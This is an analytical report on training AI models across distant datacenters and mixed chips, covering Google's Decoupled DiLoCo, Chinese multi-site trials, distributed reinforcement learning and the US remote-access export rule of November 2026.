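Google also gave three versions of the 5-billion-parameter model the same further training on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Neither Decoupled DiLoCo nor ordinary training was consistently better. The two Decoupled DiLoCo versions scored 35.4 and 28.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 23.8 for the ordinary version. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, they scored 18.6 and 18.3 against 21.4.

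### Chips of different speeds and temporary capacity

Google tested uneven hardware by training a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens with eight learners, four on one generation of its TPU chips and four on another. The chips are v5e and v5p in the paper's text, but v6e and v5p in its results table and the announcement. The slowest learners were 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10 percent of variation.

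| The syncer waits for | Goodput | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| The first learner | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| The first learner, plus a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, no chips waited, but the model learned much less because the syncer usually merged only one learner's work at a time. The grace window added a short wait that let the syncer include several learners' work without slowing any of them.

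The speed gap between sites could be much wider than this in a cross-border run. If steps at one site took twice as long, that site could miss many of the merges, because the grace window in Google's tests lasted at most about one step. The developer could give the slower site smaller batches to shorten its steps, but the syncer would then give that site's work less weight.

In another experiment, the researchers added and later removed learners during training to imitate spare capacity available at night. Each version of the run had four permanent learners and between one and 12 temporary ones. All versions used the same total compute, half of it while the temporary learners were running.

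| Extra capacity when available | Time with ordinary training | Time with Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| 300% | 0.80 | 0.62 |

A time of 1.00 means the run took as long as one with no temporary learners. Ordinary training often became slower when chips were added, because it had to pause to send the new chips the model and then exchange full gradients with more distant machines.

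The Decoupled DiLoCo times are almost exactly what one would calculate if extra learners joined and left with no delay, so they are best read as the ideal case. Even with 300 percent extra capacity, the loss rose by only 0.23 percent, equivalent to about 5 percent more compute by the conversion used for the dense DiLoCo experiments. A developer could therefore add rented chips partway through a run without much harm to the model, provided the link could carry the initial copy in time.

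### Differences from a cross-border run

Distance alone would probably not stop the system from working between countries. Even on a 15,000 km route, a round trip takes 150 milliseconds, far less than a two-step window of 20 or 40 seconds.

Google also owned the chips at every location and ran all the learners with Pathways, its software for coordinating work across many machines. When a learner failed, Google could inspect, replace and restart it. A developer renting capacity abroad may have to rely on the provider for some of that work, and a dispute or cancelled contract could remove the site permanently. The remaining site could continue from its own copy of the model, but more slowly.

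Google also used its own network within one country. It needed only 2 to 5 Gbps, which Douillard describes as relatively achievable with existing internet connections between datacenters. But a larger model would need a faster link, and a developer on a shared international route would have less control over congestion and repairs.

The mixed-hardware test is similarly limited because both TPU generations came from Google and ran the same software. A Chinese developer might have to combine Huawei chips at home with Nvidia chips abroad.

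## Chinese trials of training across distant sites and on mixed chips

Chinese researchers and telecom operators have published results from several trials, including one that trained a large model on mixed chips at nine sites. The headline figures are not directly comparable, because each is relative to a different baseline.

### DiLoCoX and the 357-fold speedup

In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 107 billion parameters over 1 Gbps links. Most of the team works at a China Mobile software subsidiary in Suzhou. The model, a slightly shortened version of Qwen1.5, ran on 160 Nvidia A800 GPUs. The team emulated the slow links by using software to limit the bandwidth between its servers, and doesn't mention adding the delay or packet loss of a long route.

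DiLoCoX adapts DiLoCo to models that are too big for one GPU by dividing the layers among the GPUs at each site. Each site trains alone for 125 steps before each exchange. It then halves the size of its pseudo-gradients by replacing large matrices with products of smaller ones, and rounds the resulting numbers to 4 bits. Together, the less frequent exchanges and the compression cut traffic about 1,000-fold compared with sending 16-bit gradients at every step. Training continues during the exchange, so each site applies the average one full round late.

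Qi and colleagues also switched off parts of the method to see what each one contributed:

| Method | Loss after 4,000 steps | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 3.90 | 10.4 |
| DiLoCoX without compression | 4.02 | 1,168 |
| DiLoCoX without overlap | 4.15 | 2,197 |
| Full DiLoCoX | 4.20 | 3,728 |

The 357-fold speedup is the last row's speed relative to the first row's, which is for ordinary training over the same 1 Gbps links. Qi and colleagues don't report the speed of the same GPUs on fast links, so the experiment can't show how much speed a developer would lose by splitting a run.

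The table allows a rough estimate of the waiting. A million tokens took 455 seconds without the overlap and 268 with it, so the overlap saved about 187 seconds. Either computing took 268 seconds and sending took 187, or the other way round, so with the overlap the chips were computing between 70 and 100 percent of the time. The run reached only about 5 percent of the chips' theoretical peak, so most of the inefficiency must have come from something other than the link.

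The loss of 4.20 is almost 8 percent above 3.90, though Qi and colleagues call the harm to learning negligible. That gap is twice the worst one in Google's DiLoCo scaling study, measured with eight copies of a tiny model. The short run may explain part of the gap, since 4,000 steps allow only about 32 merges at the initial interval. DiLoCoX is good evidence that the software works at this size, but not that the penalty would be small in a full run.

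### China Telecom's tests on real fibre

China Telecom tested much faster links on real fibre, using ordinary data and pipeline parallelism. In one test, 1,024 GPUs trained a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model over a 120 km route at more than 95 percent of the speed of centralised training, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*. Each wavelength of light in the fibre carried 800 Gbps, and losing one wavelength cut computing efficiency by more than 40 percent.

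*Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 3 percent with the same number of GPUs and the same distance. The researchers, from China Telecom and Huawei, kept more of the traffic inside each datacenter, controlled how fast each server could send data, and gave critical packets priority.

The longest test covered 500 km. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* reports that 1,024 GPUs trained a 177-billion-parameter model at 97 to 99 percent of single-datacenter speed. The two sites, Wuqing in Tianjin and Yinghai in Beijing, are less than 100 km apart, and China Telecom looped the fibre between them to reach 500 km. The loop reproduces the delay of a 500 km route, about 5 milliseconds per round trip, but not the difficulty of working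 with another operator in another country.

The result is plausible because the link carried 3.2 Tbps, enough to send the model's gradient in 0.9 seconds. If each batch held 4 million tokens and each GPU managed 300 trillion operations per second, a step would take about 14 seconds, and the exchange would add only 6 percent even if none of it overlapped with computation. The batch size and GPU speed are assumptions, because China Telecom doesn't give the GPU model, the batch size or the length of the run.

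Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and China Unicom's research institute, report training steps 31 percent shorter than with other ways of assigning network resources. *GeoPipe* used 64 Huawei Ascend chips at three datacenters and cut the share of time the pipeline sat idle by up to 79 percent. Both figures are improvements over other methods, so they don't show how the runs would compare with training at a single site.

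The national network test facility, an optical network linking 40 Chinese cities, is widely reported to be 98 percent as efficient as a single centre. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* attributes the figure to the facility's director, Liu Yunjie, but without a model, a chip count or a baseline it isn't a usable measurement. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) describes an experiment that transferred 72 terabytes of telescope data. China Mobile's record of 70 Gbps over 5,000 km, reported in 中国电子报's *中国移动围绕三大方向发布算力网络十大策源技术* (2025), was also a transfer test. The record is still relevant to a slow-exchange method, because a copy of DeepSeek's V3 would take two and a half minutes to send at that speed.

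### A production run at nine unequal sites

The strongest Chinese evidence comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the National University of Defense Technology. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training a dense 100-billion-parameter model on 2.3 trillion tokens in 33 days, with up to 10,112 chips at nine sites. The run took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, almost three times as many as Covenant-72B and a little under half as many as V3.

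The method resembles Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, with 16 ordinary servers acting as the syncer. They weight each site's changes by the number of tokens it has processed and reject changes that are abnormally large compared with recent ones. Unlike Google's system, it exchanges the whole model at once without compressing the messages, and the exchange adds to each site's training time.

Exchanges happened about every two hours. At the slowest sites, sending the parameters took 195 seconds, the update took 110 and fetching the new model took 135. The total of 440 seconds is 6 percent of two hours, which matches the overhead that Li, Chen and colleagues report. Their overhead is therefore time spent waiting, and corresponds to a compute utilisation of about 94 percent. At the fastest site, the total was 237 seconds, or about 3 percent.

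Each network connection ran at 10 to 25 Gbps, but the bandwidth between sites was probably higher. At 2 bytes per parameter, the fastest site sent 200 gigabytes in 60 seconds, or 27 Gbps, so it must have used several connections at once.

It is harder to tell how well the model learned, because there was no equivalent single-site run. The model scored 81.4 on MMLU, between Llama 3.1 70B at 79.3 and Qwen2.5-72B at 85.0, but the three had different training data. In a controlled test with a 14-billion-parameter model and 16 small emulated sites, the results were mixed:

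| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Di-PS |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.1 | 76.1 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 70.3 | 68.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 69.4 | 72.6 |

Scores this high suggest that the test started from an already trained model, which would make a penalty harder to detect.

The run is more informative about reliability. The sites had 41 failures, 31 of them at one newly built site, and recovery took an average of about 71 minutes. In a lockstep run, those failures would have stopped every chip for a total of 49 hours, or 6 percent of the run. Because the other sites kept training, the loss was closer to 1 percent of chip time, assuming recovery took equally long at every site. A developer that rents a new site should expect frequent failures there too, but this design would keep those failures from stopping the chips at home.

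Li, Chen and colleagues give the chips' theoretical speeds, which ranged from about 220 to 512 trillion operations per second, but don't name the manufacturers. They use "NPU" for any AI chip, including Nvidia's, so the run can't count as a test of Ascend and Nvidia chips together. They also don't give the distances between sites or mention a site outside China.

No published trial has connected a site in China to one abroad. China Telecom's routes were in the Beijing and Tianjin area, and DiLoCoX only emulated its slow links.

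### Ascend chips at home, Nvidia chips abroad

Most research on mixed chips addresses a harder problem than a split run would pose. Researchers combine chips from different manufacturers in one tightly connected system, where the chips exchange data within every step. Each manufacturer's communication library normally works only with that manufacturer's chips, so researchers have to build a shared one.

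*HetCCL* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Nvidia A800 servers combined with servers from another, unnamed manufacturer. Each training step took 7.6 percent longer on one server of each kind than on two Nvidia servers. In a larger test, two servers of each kind working together were 56 percent faster than the two Nvidia servers alone and 64 percent faster than the other two alone. That is about 80 percent of the combined speed the two pairs would have reached on separate jobs.

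Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, reached up to 98 percent of the speed of an all-Nvidia system. *H2* (2025) reports a "superlinear" speedup for a 100-billion-parameter model on more than 1,000 mixed chips, meaning that the combined system was faster than the separate speeds of its parts added together. This can happen when chips with more memory handle the parts of the model that need it.

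A developer can avoid most of this difficulty by using DiLoCo or a similar method. Sites in China could use only Ascend chips and sites abroad only Nvidia chips, with each site running its chip maker's software internally. Only parameters or pseudo-gradients would cross the border, and ordinary servers can exchange those regardless of which chips produced them.

The developer would still need two versions of the training program. *MindVL* (2025) explains that common training frameworks built for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, can't directly use Ascend chips, which need Huawei's CANN. Simple adaptations are costly and slow. Both versions must define exactly the same model, because a small discrepancy could make the merged model learn less well even if it doesn't crash the run.

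The chips also support different number formats. Nvidia's H100 can do arithmetic with 8-bit floating-point numbers, while Huawei's Ascend 910 series can't. Each site can use the format that suits its chips, as long as the two sites exchange data in the same format. In the nine-site run, the sites sent 16-bit numbers and the servers did the outer update in 32 bits. Models had trained reliably with this combination in smaller tests.

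Memory mainly affects speed. The Ascend chip used in *MindVL* has 64 gigabytes, compared with 80 for an H100, and reads its memory at 1,800 gigabytes per second, roughly half the H100's rate. The home site might therefore have to divide the model among more chips, but the site abroad wouldn't need to divide it the same way. Chips can differ even within an all-Huawei site. *ETH* (2026) covers runs that combine three versions of the Ascend 910B with different speeds and memory.

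The remaining problem is unequal speed. Suppose the home site processes 400,000 tokens per second, the rented site processes 600,000, and each step uses a batch of 10 million tokens:

| Division of the batch | Home site | Rented site | Length of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 million tokens, 12.5 s | 5 million tokens, 8.3 s | 12.5 s |
| In proportion to speed | 4 million tokens, 10 s | 6 million tokens, 10 s | 10 s |

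If each site processes half the text, the rented site is idle for a third of the time. Giving each site a share equal to its speed divided by the total speed removes the wait and makes the run 25 percent faster. The developer should use measured speeds, because theoretical peaks don't reflect how well the software runs on each chip. The average also has to weight the home site at 40 percent and the rented site at 60 percent, or the text processed at home would count for too much.

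The same division works when the sites exchange data only every 100 steps, since both would finish the round in 1,000 seconds. The system at the nine sites would again use weights of 40 and 60 percent. Google's formula would use about 31 and 69 percent, because it puts less weight on work done in smaller batches. Google's test on mixed chips had a much smaller speed gap, so it doesn't show which weighting is better here.

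Sites can instead merge at different times. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, Li, Chen and colleagues found that a simple asynchronous version of DiLoCo failed to learn properly even with modest speed differences between sites. Their own system worked with differences of up to 200 percent. In early small-scale experiments with gaps of more than 100-fold, however, it discarded many of the slow sites' updates, wasting that work.

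### When to leave a site out

Some sites can slow training even when the work is divided well. *GEOTRAIN* (Hoang, He and Goudarzi, 2026) presents a planner that chooses which GPUs to include in a pipeline and how many layers to give each one. The planner estimates step times in much the same way as Zhang and colleagues' pipeline formula, in which the slowest stage or link limits the speed. Adding a GPU leaves less computing for the others, but a GPU that is slow or has a poor connection can become the bottleneck.

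The researchers, from Monash University, tested this on groups of two, four and six GPUs in different clouds, with links of 100 megabits to 2 gigabits per second. The planner left one GPU unused in each group. Training steps were 36 to 61 percent shorter than with a planner that used every GPU.

In a simulation with three sites, GeoTrain dropped the site with the weakest GPUs and worst connections at every latency tested. Over 10 Gbps links, it used the other two sites together up to a base latency of 50 milliseconds. At that latency, the better site alone would have taken 1,996 milliseconds per step, and adding the other reduced this to 1,757 milliseconds. GeoTrain used only one site when the latency was 100 milliseconds or when bandwidth was low.

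These limits apply to small models trained with a pipeline. A DiLoCo run could easily tolerate the same latency, but its developer would still have to check the break-even point.

For instance, a split run with 94 percent utilisation and a compute multiplier of 1.1 has an efficiency of about 0.85 before interruptions. If the rented site provides 20 percent of the total computing power, the home site alone would achieve 0.80, so linking the two sites gains a little. If the rented site provides only 10 percent, the home site would do better on its own, so the developer should give the rented chips a separate job.

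## Reinforcement learning with remote sites: INTELLECT-2

The rented chips can do a separate job and still contribute to the same model. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers use *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. One site can generate attempts while another updates the model.

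### What crosses the link

In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method, each round goes as follows:

1. A generating site gives the model a problem and has it make several attempts.
2. Software scores each attempt, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training site compares each score with the group's average. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25 before any rescaling. The update makes attempts with positive values more likely and the others less likely.
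4. The training site sends the new parameters to the generating sites.

If every site waits for the newest version of the model, half the chips are always idle. In *asynchronous reinforcement learning*, the generating sites keep using an older version, often 2 to 5 steps behind, according to Epoch AI. This does less harm than using an old gradient, because a correct attempt is still correct if an older version generated it, and the training site still calculates each gradient from its current parameters.

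For a model with 32 billion parameters and a batch of 4,096 attempts, the traffic is very lopsided:

| Direction | Content | Size | Time at 1 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| To each generating site | New parameters, 2 bytes each | 64 GB | 8.5 minutes |
| Back to the training site | Attempts of 10,000 tokens, 4 bytes per token, with scores | 0.16 GB | 1.3 seconds |

Mixture-of-experts models can require the generating sites to send back much more data. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, describes a system in which these sites also return a record of which experts handled each token in every layer, so that the training site can use the same ones. With 60 mixture-of-experts layers, 8 experts chosen in each and 2 bytes per choice, the record takes 960 bytes per token. The batch in the table would grow to about 40 gigabytes.

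Latency matters mainly when the model uses tools during an attempt, such as running a program and reading its output. *RollArt* (2025) identifies the accumulated latency of these calls as the main overhead, ahead of bandwidth. With a 150-millisecond round trip, 50 tool calls would add 7.5 seconds to an attempt. A developer can avoid this delay by running the tools near the chips that run the model.

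### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect, which had already pretrained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, tried this arrangement in 2025. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of experiments that started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and used 285,000 mathematics and programming tasks. Anyone with suitable hardware could generate attempts at the tasks, while one trusted cluster updated the model. Epoch AI counts more than 800 participating machines.

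The cluster sent each new version of the model to relay servers, which passed it on in pieces so that the generating machines could start downloading before a relay had the whole file. Sending the 62 gigabytes took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 590 megabits per second. In the main run, the generating machines then needed 29 minutes to produce enough checked attempts for a batch, while the cluster took 21 minutes to train on a batch.

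A batch was therefore ready 43 minutes after the cluster released the version that generated it. In that time the cluster could have finished two more rounds, which matches the two-round lag the team allowed. Each round contained eight training steps, so the attempts came from a version at least 16 updates old.

Jaghouar and colleagues describe generating and training as overlapping nearly perfectly. That fits their shorter experiment, in which collecting a batch and training on it each took about 22 minutes. In the main run, the cluster would have been idle for 8 of every 29 minutes unless the machines began each batch before finishing the previous one.

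The model improved only slightly:

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The gain on AIME 2024 is less than one of the exam's 30 problems. QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement, and there was no matching single-site run for comparison. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that the logistics work, but it can't be used to measure how much the distance between sites reduced learning.

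Its successor did much better, scoring 90.8 on AIME 2024, but Prime Intellect trained it in one place. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 H200 chips. The training system pauses generation in the middle of an attempt, loads the new parameters, and continues from where it stopped. It discards any attempt that has passed through too many versions of the model. Long attempts therefore needn't delay an update, which would be just as useful between distant sites.

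### Sending only the parameters that changed

INTELLECT-2 sent the whole model to the generating sites at every update, and most of that data was unnecessary. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that a training step leaves about 99 percent of the parameters in the generating sites' copies unchanged.

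The reason is rounding. The training site keeps each parameter at 32-bit precision, but the generating sites use a 16-bit copy, in which a value changes only if it moves by roughly 1/256 of its size. For a parameter of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. A typical reinforcement learning step moves it by 0.000003, so it takes about 13 steps in the same direction before the 16-bit copy changes. Pretraining uses much larger steps, so this saving doesn't apply to it.

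The training site can send just the new values and their positions, and the generating sites end up with exactly the same model as if they had received the full model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this cut each update from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that, with 50 seconds between updates, 0.2 Gbps is enough for 90 percent utilisation, compared with 20 Gbps for sending the full model. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar reduction of about 100-fold, also without losing information.

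In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements over real distances. They trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters in the United States and generated attempts in Canada, over a link of 0.5 to 1 Gbps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a full update was 15.6 gigabytes and took about 200 seconds to send. The changes alone were 202 megabytes and took 2.9 seconds to send when the software split them over several connections. Finding and sending the changes took 7 to 12 seconds in all, while generation continued.

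The system processed 1.3 to 8.9 percent fewer tokens per second than it would have in one datacenter. Ruan and colleagues calculated the single-datacenter figure, rather than measuring it in a separate run, by replacing the measured transfer times with those of a fast local network. Longer distances reduced throughput further. With the same four generating chips spread over Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland, it was 13.7 percent lower than with all four in Canada. Sending full updates to the four countries cut throughput by 83 percent.

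When one of four generating machines disappeared, throughput briefly dropped by about two thirds, then recovered to between 80 and 90 percent of normal until a replacement arrived. Losing the only link to a foreign site would be worse, because the training site would soon run out of fresh attempts unless it could generate some at home.

Cursor has used the method at a much larger scale. It built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a 1.04-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and generated attempts in the United States and Europe. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that one cluster did all the training while four distant clusters were used in the run. The training cluster produced a new version of the model every 5 to 15 minutes.

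Accounts of the update size differ. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that ran the generation, puts the full model at 1 terabyte and the changes at perhaps a twentieth of that, or 50 gigabytes. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives "a handful of gigabytes". On a 10 Gbps link, the full model would take 13 minutes to send, 50 gigabytes 40 seconds, and 5 gigabytes 4 seconds. Both of the smaller sizes fit easily between training steps.

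Even inside one cluster, transfer time is only part of the delay. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports updates of 260 gigabytes that took 15 to 18 seconds, although the network needed only 0.7 seconds to carry the data to each machine. Gathering, converting and loading the parameters took the rest of the time.

A developer could also have several sites update the model. Miahi and Belilovsky combined their method with DiLoCo. Each training site takes eight steps alone, then sends only the changes large enough to affect the 16-bit model and saves the rest for later. This matched ordinary DiLoCo on four models while sending far less data. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the bandwidth needed for 90 percent utilisation fell from 44 Gbps to 2.6 Gbps.

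### The effect of stale attempts

Experiments disagree about how much harm old attempts do. Before INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on attempts up to four steps old, and its scores during training rose just as they did with fresh attempts. Ruan and colleagues tested their models on separate problems after 800 training steps and found a clear loss:

| Lag and update method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
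|---|---|---|
| 1 step, changed parameters only | 90.6 | 72.7 |
| 1 step, full model | 90.4 | 72.8 |
| 2 steps, full model | 88.8 | 67.4 |
| 4 steps, full model | 89.0 | 63.0 |

The first two rows nearly match, as expected, because both methods deliver the same parameters. With the longer lags, the model solved about two and three fewer of the 30 AIME problems, but that is a small sample, and on MATH-500 the four-step lag did no worse than the two-step one. Scores during training might also not reveal a drop in performance that appears only on new problems. Until someone settles this with larger models, keeping the lag to one step is safer, and small updates make that possible over an ordinary link.

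Developers can also limit the harm. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, separates generation from training for its GLM-5 model. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the software compares each token's probability at the time of generation with its probability under the current model, and restricts the token's influence if the two differ too much.

Some of this loss would occur even within one datacenter. Dzhulgakov guesses that asynchronous training reduces learning by "a few percent", which the busier chips more than make up for. A developer that already trains this way in one datacenter would lose only the additional amount caused by the extra lag.

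### How much compute could sit abroad

The amount depends on how much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generation, and estimates of that share vary widely. INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as much compute for generating as for training, which Epoch AI rounds to 4, so generation took roughly 80 percent of the total. The share was this high partly because the team discarded every group of attempts with identical scores, which give the model nothing to learn from.

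Cassano calls the idea that generation needs far more compute than training a "myth" that comes from poorly optimised software. Generating a token takes one pass through the model, while training on it takes the equivalent of three. A well-tuned system would therefore need one generating chip for every three training chips, or 25 percent of the total. At that rate, INTELLECT-2's machines would have had to generate more than 13 tokens for each one used in training, so a lot of their generating capacity probably sat idle or went to work that was discarded. Ruan and colleagues used about equal computing power for generation and training.

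Reinforcement learning's share of a whole training run is even less certain. Digital Applied (2026), a weak second-hand source from May, cites an estimate that Cursor's own training accounted for about 85 percent of the compute behind Composer 2.5, and Kimi K2.5's original training for the rest. That 85 percent may include further pretraining on code. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) also reports that Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for the earlier Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining its base model.

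Cursor is unusual because it starts from other companies' models. But the industry research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI also kept the same base model from o1 to GPT-5 and got its gains over 18 months from later training. This suggests that the share can be large at a general developer too, though it doesn't give a number.

Multiplying the two shares gives the part of a run's compute that a developer could place abroad just by generating attempts there:

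| Reinforcement learning's share of the run | Generation is 25% of it | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 5% | 8% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 40% |
| 85% | 21% | 43% | 68% |

Final training runs account for a small part of developers' spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the share at about 10 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 12 percent for Z.ai and 23 percent for MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The rest goes to running experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never release. Many of those jobs fit inside a single site, so a developer could keep a lot of rented chips busy without a fast link to China.

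## Chinese developers' rented capacity abroad and the US rule of November 2026

Chinese developers already rent a lot of chips abroad, but in every published case they moved whole jobs to another country instead of training a model partly in China and partly outside it.

### What Chinese developers rent

Chinese developers rent chips abroad because an older US restriction makes buying them difficult. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control office, said in guidance issued in May that exporters need a US licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country. This restriction didn't cover renting time on chips in someone else's datacenter. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009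 opinion in which the bureau concluded that US export rules didn't cover computing power supplied over a network. The bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014.

The Wall Street Journal published the clearest description of such a job in June 2025. It reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They loaded their training data onto about 300 servers with Nvidia chips that their employer had rented there, and planned to bring the finished model home. The whole run was to take place in Malaysia, so the company needed no fast link to China.

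In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in datacenters across Southeast Asia. That same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. A company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a datacenter in Johor, Malaysia, according to a New York Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The Johor report is evidence that Alibaba used the site, but not that it trained a model there.

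Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, also depends on capacity abroad. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all that capacity. If computing power alone set the pace, a doubled interval would mean that about half of Moonshot's computing power is abroad. This inference is rough because moving the work to China would also cause delays.

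There is much less evidence for the Gulf, and none of these reports describes Chinese training there. *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a US measure from July that opens the way for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips without a licence. The measure could add a lot of capacity to the region, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers rent any of it. For now, a run split between China and the Gulf is hypothetical, while one split between China and Malaysia would at least use a country where Chinese companies have rented chips for training.

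### Who needs a licence under the new rule

The US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips it covers needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a datacenter providing "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese developer therefore counts as Chinese. Some news summaries describe the rule less precisely, as treating remote access to chips as an export.

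In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't use its failure to ask as an excuse. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) summarizes the rule as requiring datacenters and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership.

The control also applies to chips after their first sale. An operator that bought them for a local customer would need a licence before providing a Chinese developer with more than the permitted amount of computing power. The control still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

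Datacenters that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", which could stop them from buying new Nvidia chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so it isn't settled whether those rentals were legal.

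The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on a social network. ByteDance and Alibaba both run large ones. The exemption does not cover training a language model, so an operator serving such a company has to know what the chips are used for as well as who is renting them.

The law firm's description does not limit the control to training, so a large overseas datacenter that only runs finished models for a Chinese company would also need a licence. The bureau, however, presents the rule mainly as a way to prevent the training of advanced models.

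The details could still change, because this is an interim rule and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

### How much computing power counts as significant

The limit is 12 million total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

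An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit of 12 million. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 reach it. The measure uses theoretical peak speed, so chips count in full even if they spend half their time waiting for another site.

At the 300 trillion useful operations per second assumed earlier for each chip, 760 H100s would need a little over five months to do the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3, and more than 80 years for a run as large as Grok 4's. The limit is therefore far too low for frontier pretraining, but not for a model like V3.

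The table compares the size of the runs and rentals described so far with the limit. It does not show which of them would have needed a licence.

| Run or rental | Approximate TPP | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 112 H100s | 1.8 million | 15% |
| Covenant-72B, 160 B200s | 5.8 million | 48% |
| Malaysian rental of 2025, if its 300 servers each held eight H100s | 38 million | 3 times |
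| Chinese run at nine sites, if the reported speeds are for 16-bit numbers | 36–83 million | 3–7 times |
| INF Tech's Blackwell chips in Jakarta | 83 million | 7 times |
| Run as large as Grok 4's, completed in 100 days on 230,000 H100s | 3.6 billion | 300 times |

The limit applies to a single datacenter or to several "linked data centers" added together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

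A rule that counted each building separately would miss a run like the nine-site one in China if it took place at rented sites abroad. The chips in that run averaged 4 to 9 million TPP per site, which is below the limit, but their total was well above it.

Two rented sites that train one model would probably count as linked, since they share a workload and keep copies of the same parameters. It's less clear whether a developer's own site in China would count towards the total of a rented site in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster calls the method for adding sites together a key issue for public comments. For a large run, the question of the Chinese site hardly matters, because the rented part alone would exceed the limit.

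### Malaysia, its neighbours and the Gulf

The remote-access control applies to overseas datacenters in any country. A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company is involved. The bureau considers these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted to a buyer who couldn't have obtained them legally.

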